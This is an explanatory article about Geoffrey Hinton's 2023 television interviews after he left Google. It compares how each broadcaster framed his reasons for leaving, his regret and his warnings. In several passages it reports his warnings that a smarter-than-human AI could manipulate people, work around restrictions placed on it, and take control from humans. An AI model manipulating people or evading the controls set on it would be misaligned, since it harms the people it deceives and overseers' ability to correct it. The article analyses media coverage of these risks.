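# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 television interviews after leaving Google

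## Who Hinton was and how the story broke

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who works on neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023, when he was 75, *The New York Times* reported that he was leaving Google after ten years. By 9 May he had given interviews to the BBC, CNN and two programmes on the American public broadcaster PBS, warning that AI systems might become more intelligent than people and take control from them, a danger he called the existential threat. In October he repeated the warning on *60 Minutes*, a CBS news programme.

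All of these programmes called him the "godfather of AI", a press nickname that can mislead newcomers. Hinton did not found the field, which researchers already called "artificial intelligence" in 1956, when he was eight. The nickname refers to his work on neural networks. When he won the Turing Award, the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton* still used a narrower version, the "godfather" of deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers. By 2023 most outlets had dropped the qualification. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* also applied the nickname to his colleague Yoshua Bengio, "another so-called godfather of AI".

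### Career

Hinton earned a degree in experimental psychology from Cambridge in 1970 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh in 1978, according to the QEPrize's profile, *Professor Geoffrey Hinton*. He then held posts at Sussex, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon before settling at the University of Toronto. He wanted computers to learn somewhat as a brain does, but for much of that time few computer scientists expected the idea to work. He told the University of Toronto that people in machine learning had become "thoroughly disenchanted" with it. His doctoral adviser also had doubts, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* repeats his memory that their weekly meetings sometimes "ended in a shouting match."

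Opinion turned in 2012, when a network built by Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the next-best error rate in ImageNet, a contest for programs that identify what is in a photograph. The three incorporated a company that year, and Google bought it in 2013. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* gave no price; Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, put it at $44 million. The students moved to Google (Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT), while Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. The job he gave up ten years later was therefore half-time, though senior, with the title of vice president and engineering fellow.

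Broadcasters in 2023 cited Hinton's 2018 Turing Award as his credential, usually calling it the Nobel Prize of computing. He shared the award with Bengio and with Yann LeCun of Facebook. He later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton, according to the editor's note above Bennett and Cuevas's *'Godfather of AI' discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*.

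### Neural networks and large language models

A neural network consists of layers of simple, connected units. It is modeled on the brain, which Hinton described in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*: "Neurons get inputs. If they get enough input, they go ping." An artificial unit does this with arithmetic. It multiplies each number from the layer below by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is high enough.

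Suppose a unit receives the number 1 from each of two units in the layer below, along connections with strengths of 0.8 and −0.3. It multiplies each number by the strength of its connection and adds the results, then passes the total, 0.5, to the next layer. If the second strength were −0.9, the total would be −0.1, and in the most common design the unit would pass on 0. These connection strengths are called the network's weights, and they store what it has learned.

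The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have brought the output closer to that answer, shifts each weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next example. This is hard to do for millions of weights at once. Backpropagation, a now-standard algorithm that Hinton and others introduced in the 1980s, does it by starting from the error at the output and working back through the network one layer at a time. Carnegie Mellon University credits Hinton with demonstrating that networks trained this way could solve problems that people had thought beyond their reach.

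A large language model is a very big neural network that developers have trained to predict the next word of a text. Text is convenient training material because it comes with its own answers. The program hides the next word, the network gives a probability to each word that might come there, and the weights shift so that the real word would have scored higher. After "the capital of France is", a trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a reply, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, over and over. (In practice the units of prediction are often pieces of words.)

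The press often confused the names of AI products and models. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a product that people type questions into. GPT-4 is one of the language models ChatGPT has used, after further training to make the model's replies useful in conversation. Bard was Google's rival chatbot.

Two properties of weights matter to Hinton's later arguments. Weights are only numbers, so a company can copy them exactly onto thousands of machines. A network also has so many weights that even the people who built it cannot tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

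### Why AI was already in the news

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023), a summary from the American think tank ITIF, it had 57 million users at the end of December and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. The ChatGPT figure is an estimate by the bank UBS, based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb, as Hu reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The estimate could be off by a fair amount without changing the comparison much.

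GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it achieved top-level scores on standardised tests, including the bar exam, and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the release as the latest step in a fast-moving contest between technology companies. Google released Bard the same month. Fake pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket spread online. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February, told the Associated Press that chatbots had made AI "a national conversation and an international conversation" that was no longer confined to experts; The Christian Science Monitor carried the agency's report as *Heed the warning signs?*. On 4 May, during Hinton's round of interviews, Vice President Kamala Harris met executives from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the risks.

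### The pause letter

Interviewers also asked Hinton about the Future of Life Institute's open letter from that March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not quickly agree. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them.

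The letter's request was narrower than many readers and viewers will have gathered. The signatories wrote that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and the letter did not require companies to withdraw chatbots already in use. Prakash nonetheless described it as asking for "a ban on the development of advanced A.I. systems".

Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the open letter. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Smithsonian Magazine counted about 1,400 technology leaders among the signatories around that time, and the letter's own page later listed 31,810 signatures. The magazine also names LeCun as a signatory, which looks like a mistake. The Associated Press contrasted him with Bengio on this point, and he told *MIT Technology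 Review* that he "completely" disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate people simply by being smarter. Hinton did not sign either, because he thought a pause unworkable. The three winners of the 2018 prize therefore held three different positions, which viewers would not have known if they heard only that "the godfather of AI" was worried.

The letter had already raised the fear that Hinton would later describe on television. It asked whether anyone should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The warning was a few weeks old by May, so the news was that a man with Hinton's record had left Google and was now giving it.

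### The New York Times article

Cade Metz broke the story in the *Times* on Monday, 1 May. Hinton had told Google of his decision in March and had spoken with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the Thursday before publication, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Hinton told Metz that he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Metz also reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, which other outlets quickly put in their headlines. Hinton later clarified on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google.

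Much of what other outlets repeated from the article was about people using AI to do harm, or the harm AI might do to working life. Hinton expected a flood of fake text and images, after which the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He found it hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors" from using the technology for bad things. He thought AI would take over drudge work and perhaps more. He also worried about the race between companies and thought they should not scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

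In the article, Hinton also said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further off. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, summed up the interview as a warning that AI could spread misinformation "and, eventually, threaten humanity". Hinton would spend far more time on the threat to humanity in his television interviews.

Broadcasters and other outlets drew on the *Times* report from the first hours. The BBC attributed the resignation to Hinton's statement to the newspaper and asked him to say more about the "bad actors". Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, CNN's write-up of its interview, credited the *Times* with the news. Hinton had evidently prepared for some of this, since Lazarus (2023) recalls in *The godfather of AI*, published in *The Spectator*, that they sat down together ten minutes after the story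 appeared. He was selective about whom he spoke to next. On Tuesday he declined to comment further to the Associated Press, which reported that he would say more at a conference the following day, but he appeared on CNN that afternoon.

### The broadcasts

The BBC dates its interview to Monday, the day of the *Times* story. Some outlets, including *Fortune* in Taylor's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (2023), gave Tuesday, 2 May, but the BBC is the better authority on its own recording. CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) aired its interview on Tuesday afternoon, between an interview with a senator and a report on abortion law. It lasted about four minutes, judging by the time marks in the transcript.

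PBS gave Hinton more time. PBS NewsHour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023) ran for nearly eight and a half minutes, with Hinton speaking from London. He also appeared on *Amanpour and Company*, which airs on PBS and has CNN as a partner. PBS's transcript of that interview, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), is about twice as long as the *NewsHour* transcript.

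These three were question-and-answer studio interviews with little or no narration. 60 Minutes' *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023) was a feature report that combined interview extracts with narration and filmed scenes. CBS had also interviewed Hinton earlier, in March; CBS (2023) gives the air date as 25 March.

| Date in 2023 | Programme | Interviewer | Format | Running time |
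|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May (recorded) | BBC News | Not named | Recorded interview, with a video clip and an article online | Not given |
| 2 May | CNN, *The Lead* | Jake Tapper | Studio interview | About 4 min (estimate) |
| 5 May | PBS NewsHour | Geoff Bennett | Studio interview | 8 min 26 s |
| 9 May | *Amanpour and Company* (PBS, with CNN) | Hari Sreenivasan | Studio interview | Not given |
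| 8 October | 60 Minutes (CBS) | Scott Pelley | Feature report | 13 min |

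## How each programme explained why he left Google

The five programmes gave different reasons for Hinton's departure. Jake Tapper said on CNN that Hinton had left so he could speak freely. Geoff Bennett of *NewsHour* said Hinton was quitting over his worries about AI. The BBC reported that his age had played a part. In October, Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes* said Hinton had retired after ten happy years at Google.

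The coverage mixed up three explanations. The first is that Hinton resigned in protest at what Google was doing. The second is that he was 75 and would have retired anyway. The third is that he had no quarrel with Google but wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on his employer. If he resigned in protest, something had presumably gone wrong inside Google. If he gave up a senior post to deliver a warning, viewers might reasonably take the warning more seriously. If he was about to retire, he gave up much less, and viewers have to judge the warning by its arguments.

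Hinton had left a job on principle before. In the 1980s, Metz reports, he left a professorship at Carnegie Mellon and moved to Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. (Lazarus says the funder was the State Department, but Metz is probably right, since the Defense Department paid for most American AI research at the time.) Anyone who knew this might have expected his departure from Google in 2023 to be another protest.

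### The *Times* article and Hinton's tweet

Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could "freely speak out about the risks of A.I." Near the top of the article, Metz also described him as joining "a growing chorus of critics" of companies that were racing toward danger, and further down he reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. A reader could easily conclude from these two passages that Hinton would now criticise these companies, which the first statement alone doesn't imply.

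Hinton read it that way too and objected the same day. In a tweet on 1 May he wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes two tweets from soon afterwards in which he softened his objection, writing "Maybe I over-reacted" and explaining that he was "just correcting a nuance". He also defended the *Times* against a claim that it was garbage, saying it had great reporters.

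The article was less critical of Google than the tweet might suggest. Metz reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, and that it began rushing out chatbots after Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine. Hinton told Lazarus much the same on the day the story broke, saying that Google had chatbots early and "behaved very responsibly" by not releasing them, but had no choice once OpenAI's technology had gone to Microsoft. Two days later he spoke at *MIT Technology Review*'s EmTech Digital conference. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said there that under capitalism nobody could stop Google from competing with Microsoft, and that he did not think Google had done anything wrong.

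Hinton criticised the race between the companies, which Google was part of, but he blamed the competition, and to some extent Microsoft, and declined to blame his old employer. Several outlets left out this distinction, which is a fine one for a short news item. Popular Science wrote that he had quit "to more freely criticize the industry he helped create", and VentureBeat wrote that he had resigned "over ethical fears". Truth or Fiction judged it true that he had resigned to discuss the risks of AI, but did not consider whether he was retiring anyway.

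Reporters also disagreed about when Hinton had resigned. Popular Science said he had told Google in March. Metz, who had interviewed him, wrote on 1 May that he had given notice "last month", which would be April. CNN's news story, which the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times carried, said he had resigned the previous week, perhaps because he had spoken to Pichai by phone that Thursday. Metz is the best authority, and the March date looks like a mistake.

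### Google's statement

Google replied through Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. In the fuller text that VentureBeat printed, Dean credited Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs in AI", thanked him for his decade at the company and recalled their many conversations, adding, "I'll miss him, and I wish him well!" He then said that Google had been among the first companies to publish principles for AI, that it remained committed to "a responsible approach", and that it was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly".

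Metz and the BBC quoted only the part of Dean's statement about responsibility and risk. Readers who saw only that part beside Hinton's warnings would naturally have taken it as Google's answer to an accusation. Most of the statement was a goodbye from a colleague. Dean gave no reason for the departure and disputed nothing Hinton had said. CNN's report kept some of the warmth, including Dean's thanks for Hinton's ten years of work.

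### His answers to the programmes

The BBC was the only broadcaster in May to report Hinton's plainest reason for leaving, his age: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." Its reporter wrote that he "accepted" that age had played into the decision, as though this were a concession, and placed the remark below his warnings. Another reason he gave the BBC was that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and they were "more credible if I don't work for Google". This makes sense, because an employee's praise sounds like public relations, but it only works if people don't think he left in anger.

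On CNN, Tapper's explanation changed within an hour. He opened the programme by promising an interview with a man who had left Google "just so he could speak freely" about the dangers of AI. When Hinton came on about forty minutes later, Tapper told him that he had left "in part because you want to focus solely on your concerns about A.I." The "in part" was accurate, but the wish to focus on his concerns was a new reason. Hinton never took it up, because Tapper went straight on to ask how AI could kill people. Only later, when Tapper asked about researchers who had clashed with Google before him, did Hinton touch on the subject, saying it was "easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first".

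WNYC Studios' radio programme *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* later used a clip from that CNN interview to explain why he left. The host, Brooke Gladstone, said that he had left "specifically so that he could", and the clip completed her sentence with his remark about blowing the whistle. Hinton had made that remark in response to Tapper's question about what regulation should look like, not as a reason for leaving.

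On *NewsHour*, Bennett and Cuevas described him as "quitting Google over his worries about the future of A.I." Quitting "over" something usually implies a protest. Bennett then asked what he was now free to say that he could not have said at Google, and Hinton rejected the premise: "It wasn't that I couldn't express it freely". He said that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves because they think about how their words will affect it. He wanted to discuss the risks of superintelligent AI without censoring himself in this way.

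His record partly supports his account. In 2021, while he was at Google, he warned in a commencement address for the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that not all of AI's effects would be good. The Daily Times quotes him saying that lethal autonomous weapons were "much more terrifying than the prospect of robots taking over", which he then thought was a very long way off. So he could talk publicly about some dangers while he worked there. By the time he was leaving, he wanted to warn that systems of the kind Google was building might take control from people, which was presumably harder to do as an employee than warning about weapons.

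On *Amanpour and Company*, Christiane Amanpour introduced Hinton as someone who "quit to speak freely and to raise awareness of the risks". Hari Sreenivasan then asked him a similar question, about what he could say today that he could not have said a few months earlier. "Not much, really," Hinton answered, according to PBS's transcript. He said he had held back out of honesty, because Google had been paying him and he did not think it right to take the money and ignore the company's interests.

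Then, unprompted, he complained that everybody wanted to "spin the story as I left Google because they were doing bad things", which he called "more or less the opposite of the truth". Saying "everybody" was unfair to the broadcasters, since Amanpour, Sreenivasan and Tapper had not suggested it, although Bennett's "over his worries" came close. The complaint fits some of the written coverage better.

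CBS's October coverage did not mention the dispute over his departure. The script in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), which CBS updated for a repeat the following year, says he "retired after what he calls 10 happy years at Google". Pelley said this at the end of a passage about Hinton's family, just before a joke about having more academic citations than his father. He did not mention the *Times* interview or any wish to speak freely. A second CBS News article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, also says that he "retired from Google earlier this year".

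### What he has said since

Hinton explained his departure again in June 2025 on *Godfather of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He told the host, Steven Bartlett, that the main reason he left "was because I was 75 and I wanted to retire", and joked that he had done a very bad job of retiring. He said he had been finding it harder to program and was making many more mistakes. He chose "the precise timing" so that he could talk openly about AI safety at the *MIT Technology Review* conference.

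Bartlett asked whether he could have done that as an employee. Hinton said he could have, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and told him he could do whatever he liked on AI safety. But he said it would have felt wrong to say things that might damage the company, even if he could have got away with it. He also said he had not left because he was "cross with anything Google was doing".

He gave a similar account that December to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said he had always planned to retire at 75. "I didn't leave Google just to speak freely," he said, contradicting Tapper's "just so he could speak freely." But he said he had timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the *Times* on 1 May. He had the date slightly wrong, since Metz interviewed him the week before and the article was published on 1 May. The conference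 was two days after publication, so the two versions of the timing are roughly consistent.

Hinton was already giving these reasons on the day the story broke, which is some evidence that he did not later recast his departure as a retirement out of kindness to Google. He told Lazarus that his motives were "complicated". He was 75 and struggled to keep track of the fine details that technical work requires, he wanted the public to believe him when he praised Google, and he wanted to escape the "inevitable self-censorship" of working for an organisation. Between 2023 and 2025 he mainly changed how he ranked these reasons.

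| Date | Where he said it | Age or retirement | Freedom to speak | More credible praise of Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | His first tweet | No | Yes | No |
| 1 May 2023 | BBC | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 May 2023 | Lazarus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 May 2023 | CNN | No | Yes | No |
| 5 May 2023 | Bennett and Cuevas | No | Yes | No |
| 9 May 2023 | PBS (*Amanpour and Company*) | No | Yes | Yes |
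| June 2025 | The Diary Of A CEO | Yes, as the main reason | Yes, for the timing | No |
| December 2025 | Zhao | Yes, as a long-standing plan | Yes, for the timing | No |

Hinton's age does not come up in any of the three American television interviews in May, probably more because of the questions than because he was reticent. Bennett and Sreenivasan asked what he could say now that he had left Google, and he answered that. His own tweet also gave freedom to speak as the reason and didn't mention his age, so it would be harsh to blame Tapper or Amanpour for repeating that reason.

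Politeness towards Google also seems a poor explanation for the later emphasis on retirement. In the same conversation with Bartlett, Hinton said that big companies will do whatever it takes to make more profit and need strong regulation. He also suggested that Google had held its chatbots back partly to protect its reputation, a less flattering account than he gave in 2023. He is unlikely to have volunteered that if he was holding back criticism out of loyalty. He had also joined Google at 65 to earn enough money to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and after ten years he had presumably done so. The only important claim that rests on his word alone is that Google asked him to stay.

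All of this counts heavily against the idea that he left in protest. Retirement best explains why he left, and freedom to speak explains why he did so that spring. Of the broadcasters' accounts in 2023, the BBC's comes closest because it reported his age, his warning and his wish to praise Google credibly, though it left out self-censorship. *60 Minutes* gave the main reason but omitted the timing, which had made his departure news. Tapper was right to say "in part" but wrong to say "just". Hinton gave the fullest account in a magazine, where he told Lazarus his three reasons.

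### The regret

The line that other outlets repeated most was Metz's paraphrase of Hinton, "A part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work." Metz followed it with a direct quotation in which Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. Metz ended the article by reporting that Hinton had stopped paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, on the pull of a "technically sweet" problem. Hinton used to do so when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous.

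Other outlets soon dropped the qualification. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton "regrets the work he has devoted his life to" because people could misuse AI. Metz had written that only part of him felt regret, and had not linked that regret to misuse. Hinton's remark about "bad actors" comes several paragraphs later in Metz's article. The BBC shortened the line to "saying he now regretted his work". Its reporter had spoken to Hinton that same day, but the article includes nothing from him about regret.

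Lazarus did ask him about regret, also on 1 May, and got a different answer: "I don't really have regrets." Hinton repeated the excuse that somebody else would have done the work, then gave a better argument, that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked large and certain and the risks distant and uncertain. He said the choice might look unfortunate now but was "a wise decision at the time". None of the American television interviewers asked about regret in May. The *Times* returned to the subject at the end of the month in an episode of its podcast The Daily, *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023).

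In his *60 Minutes* narration, Pelley reported Hinton as saying that he has "no regrets because of AI's potential for good", and the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* repeated the line. Viewers did not hear this from Hinton himself, and the *Times* had also paraphrased him when it reported his regret.

Hinton has since explained himself at more length, and the two versions are more alike than they seem. At a press conference in Stockholm before he received his Nobel Prize, he said that he had no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something you knew at the time you should not do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). But he thought his work might have been unfortunate, because superintelligence was coming faster than he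 had expected, and he wished he had thought about safety earlier. A year later he gave Zhao the same answer, and Sun (2025) quotes him saying that he had not been very aware of the risks when he was helping to develop AI. Zhao calls the other kind of regret hindsight regret, which a person can feel about a decision that was reasonable when they made it.

Given that distinction, Metz's "a part of him" fairly describes a man who would do it again but does not much like how it is turning out. The BBC's version is wrong, or at least far too strong. Pelley was right that Hinton felt no guilt, but he gave an incomplete reason. Hinton defends himself by citing what he knew at the time as well as the good AI might do, and "no regrets" leaves out his wish that he had worried sooner.

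Hinton told Zhao that if he had never worked on AI, its development might have been delayed by "a week or two", so he did not feel very guilty. He contrasted himself with Newton and Einstein, whose absence might have delayed progress by decades. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Bartlett, that he pushed neural networks for about 50 years while few others believed in them, and attracted the best students because so few universities had groups working on the idea. Other people did work on neural networks, and someone would presumably have made the same advances eventually, but a week or two seems much too short.

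## The words chosen for openings, headlines and clips

Other outlets repeated Hinton's line about regret without its qualification, and the same thing happened to several of his statements about AI. Many people see only an interview's headline, the title of a web clip, or the tease, a short preview at the start of a programme. The five broadcasters worded these very differently. No producer or editor appears to have publicly explained the choices, but readers can compare the wording with Hinton's answers.

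### The BBC's "quite scary"

The BBC put "dangers" in its headline and opened its article with Hinton's resignation. The third paragraph was the first to report what he had told the BBC, that some of the dangers of AI chatbots were "quite scary". Only "quite scary" is Hinton's wording, and the BBC printed no more of the answer. The quotation in the next paragraph is calmer. Hinton said chatbots were "not more intelligent than us, as far as I can tell", though he thought they soon might be.

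Hinton's view that the work should continue appeared another twenty paragraphs down. He expected AI to do far more good than harm in the near future, and he did not "think we should stop developing this stuff". Even readers who get that far could easily miss this, because it comes under the subheading "We need to take a step back", which quotes Bengio on the pause letter. Anyone skimming an article about Hinton would probably attribute those words to him and conclude the opposite of what he said.

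The lead and the later passage are consistent, since a person can find some of a technology's dangers scary and still expect it to do more good than harm for years. But read alone, the lead suggests that Hinton wanted to halt development, and the later passage could make him seem more optimistic than he was, since he limited his optimism to the shorter term. He also told the BBC that governments had to make sure developers gave "a lot of thought" to stopping AI from "going rogue". His overall position was that development should continue while people worked hard to keep control of AI, which is less dramatic than "quite scary" and harder to fit in a headline.

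He gave the BBC a second reason for not stopping, that China "would just get a big lead". Even someone who badly wanted AI research to end could say that a halt in one country wouldn't work. On CNN the next day he gave only this reason, saying "I don't think we can stop the progress", so Tapper's viewers didn't hear that he thought development was worth continuing. He did tell Bennett on *NewsHour* that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". None of the broadcasters used any of these remarks in an opening or a headline.

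In fairness to the BBC, Hinton's resignation and warning were the news that day, and "some of the dangers" was more careful than the wording several other outlets used. The title of its web video also referred only to "AI dangers". In the quotation the BBC printed with the video, which was milder still, Hinton said he could now speak freely about "what I think the dangers might be".

### Killing humans and blowing the whistle on CNN

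Tapper announced the interview twice before it began, both times without a clip of Hinton. He mentioned it in the opening tease after the southern border and the debt ceiling. Before the last commercial break, he promised to explain why Hinton had quit Google "to be here today with a warning". He then introduced the interview as "a dire warning".

The interviewer's first question contained the words that CNN later used for its web clip. He told Hinton that he had spoken out about how AI might "possibly figure out a way to kill humans", and asked, "How could it kill humans?" Hinton answered a slightly different question, saying that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned that from them, and that it would find ways around any restrictions because it can program. He said it would get people "to do what it wants". Hinton never used the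 word "kill" in the interview, though he did not object to it. He came closest when he mentioned robots fighting wars, as an example of people misusing AI.

Longterm Wiki, a website that keeps copies of sources on AI risk, has an archived CNN page with a clip of 1 minute 18 seconds. According to the clip's title, the "Godfather of AI" says that "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". The clip appeared at the top of CNN's first article about the departure, Korn's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s ‘dangers’*, which had a sober headline in contrast to the clip's lurid title.

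The first half of the clip title presents Tapper's phrase as Hinton's statement. On CNN Hinton talked about control, but he raised the question of human survival in other interviews. On the same day, *MIT Technology Review* published an interview in which, as Taylor quotes it, he said that AI would become much more intelligent than people and asked, "How do we survive that?" A week later he told Sreenivasan that there might be no people left in a few hundred years.

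The second half, "There might be no way to stop it", seems to combine two of Hinton's answers. When Tapper asked whether to "pull the plug", Hinton said it was not clear "that we can solve this problem", meaning the problem of keeping control, and that he wanted a big effort to find a solution. He then said separately that nobody could stop the progress of AI, because of China. The line is a tolerable summary of his doubts about control, but it leaves out the effort he was asking for.

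CNN's own write-up does not mention killing. Korn led with Hinton deciding that he "had to 'blow the whistle'" on the technology, in both the headline and the first sentence. In the four-minute interview, Hinton said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" and say that people should worry seriously about AI getting control over them. He added that preventing this would be very hard and that he did not have the solutions. Korn changed "want to" to "had to" and dropped "sort of", but restored both in the second paragraph, which gives the quotation nearly in full. Beyond the headline, the article is a good account of the interview, and it ends with Hinton's admission that he had no solution.

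Korn is also useful for checking CNN's transcript, which the network labels a rush version. In the transcript, Hinton mentions "a few examples" of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, which would be mildly reassuring. Korn has "very few examples", which must be right, because Hinton's argument depends on such examples being rare.

### The openings on PBS

*NewsHour* was the only one of the five programmes to put a possible remedy first. PBS NewsHour's *May 5, 2023* (2023), the transcript of the whole broadcast, begins with three headlines, the last of which is Hinton's interview. Bennett said the so-called godfather of AI was warning about dangers to society. Hinton then appeared, saying that "we can actually have international collaboration" in this area because "the machines taking over is a threat for everybody".

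The sentence came from the middle of an answer about what to do when AI moves faster than governments can legislate. Hinton began by saying he had gone public to attract more resources and more creative scientists "to get into this area", so the "area" was research on keeping AI under control. The opening left out that context and his reason for expecting countries to cooperate, a comparison with global nuclear war, which he said people had worked together to make less likely. Viewers heard only a hopeful statement that already assumed a takeover by machines.

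The programme opened with a hopeful point about collaboration, but PBS left it out of the interview's online title, *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society*. Later in the programme, Bennett asked two regular commentators, David Brooks and Jonathan Capehart, what they made of AI, and said it had been "really stunning" to hear Hinton talk about the potential for machines to take over. Brooks thought the danger was probably a long way off, though he allowed that Hinton was a lot smarter than he was, and joked about a "slight peril that it will take over the Earth". Capehart asked whether this wasn't the plot of "Terminator". Neither of them took up the point about collaboration.

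*Amanpour and Company* had the bleakest opening of May. PBS's *May 9, 2023* (2023), another full-programme transcript, records a tease in which Hinton says it is possible that people will have no way to control superintelligences and that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Amanpour then asked whether AI was "an even greater threat to our existence" and answered, "The godfather of A.I. says it is."

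Amanpour did not say what the threat was greater than, but she had just announced an item about Swiss women taking their government to court over global warming, so she presumably meant climate change. When she introduced the interview later in the programme, she said more cautiously that Hinton believed the threat "might be even more urgent than climate change". He makes neither comparison in the interview, where climate change comes up only as something AI will help scientists to understand. The comparison came from an interview he had given to Reuters. *Fortune* had put it in a headline the day before Amanpour's programme, in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023). The headline also quotes Hinton's remark "It's not at all clear what you should do", which is more about the lack of a remedy than the size of the threat.

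Sreenivasan had asked Hinton whether he was optimistic. In the full answer, which PBS printed with the interview, Hinton called optimism and pessimism equally foolish, saying "We just don't know what's going to happen." He said people should put a lot of effort into making the outcome as good as it could be. He said the line about a passing phase only after that, and finished it with "that's possible. We just don't know." He then compared predicting the future to looking into fog, where one sees clearly for about 100 yards and then hits a wall, which he put at about five years away.

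The producers left "It's possible" in the clip, so they didn't misquote Hinton. But Amanpour then said that he "says it is", even though he had said twice in one answer that nobody knows what will happen.

PBS also put "Existential Threat" in quotation marks in the title of the interview's web page. The phrase is Hinton's, and he used it to mean AI taking control from people. A reader who sees only the title will probably think of extinction, which he raised as one possible result but did not include in his definition. The title also could not convey that he saw "one, in a sense, positive thing" about the threat, which is that every country has a reason to prevent it.

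### CBS's "might take over"

Pelley opened the *60 Minutes* report by telling viewers that whether they thought AI would "save the world or end it", they had Hinton to thank. He said there was "a chance the machines could take over" and then asked Hinton, "Does humanity know what it's doing?" Hinton said no. CBS News later updated the script for a repeat, but this exchange was in the original transcript, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus annotated in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*

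CBS based the title of its 60 Minutes web clip on a line from near the end of the interview. In the title, Hinton warns that AI "might take over" one day "if it isn't developed responsibly". In the broadcast, Pelley asked for a path that ensures safety, and Hinton said he could not see one that guaranteed it. He said people usually get something wrong the first time they deal with it, and that they must not get this wrong. When Pelley asked why, Hinton said, "Well, because they might take over." Pelley pressed him, and he called it a possibility. Asked why AI systems would want to take over, he began, "I'm not saying it will happen."

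CBS kept Hinton's "might", so the title is fair on the most important point. But it adds a condition about responsible development that he didn't state in this exchange. The condition implies that responsible developers would avert a takeover, when Hinton had just said that he knew of no way to guarantee safety. CBS's own description under the title includes the words "There's no guaranteed path to safety". The title is therefore more reassuring than the interview, which is unusual among these examples and easy to overlook beside the words "take over".

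CBS reused the title for the June 2024 repeat but called a later upload just *Geoffrey Hinton: "The Godfather of AI"*. The upload's description still mentions the missing guarantee. The companion article on CBS News was gentler from the start. It opened with Hinton's wish that governments, companies and developers would consider how to advance AI safely, and it followed its mention of a takeover with "I'm not saying it will happen" in the next line.

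Hinton's own university, the University of Toronto, also dropped a qualification in its headline about the broadcast. It wrote that humanity is at a "turning point" with AI, whereas Hinton had said that people may look back and see this as "a kind of turning point", and added, "I don't know."

| Lead | Who said it | Full answer | Qualification left out |
|---|---|---|---|
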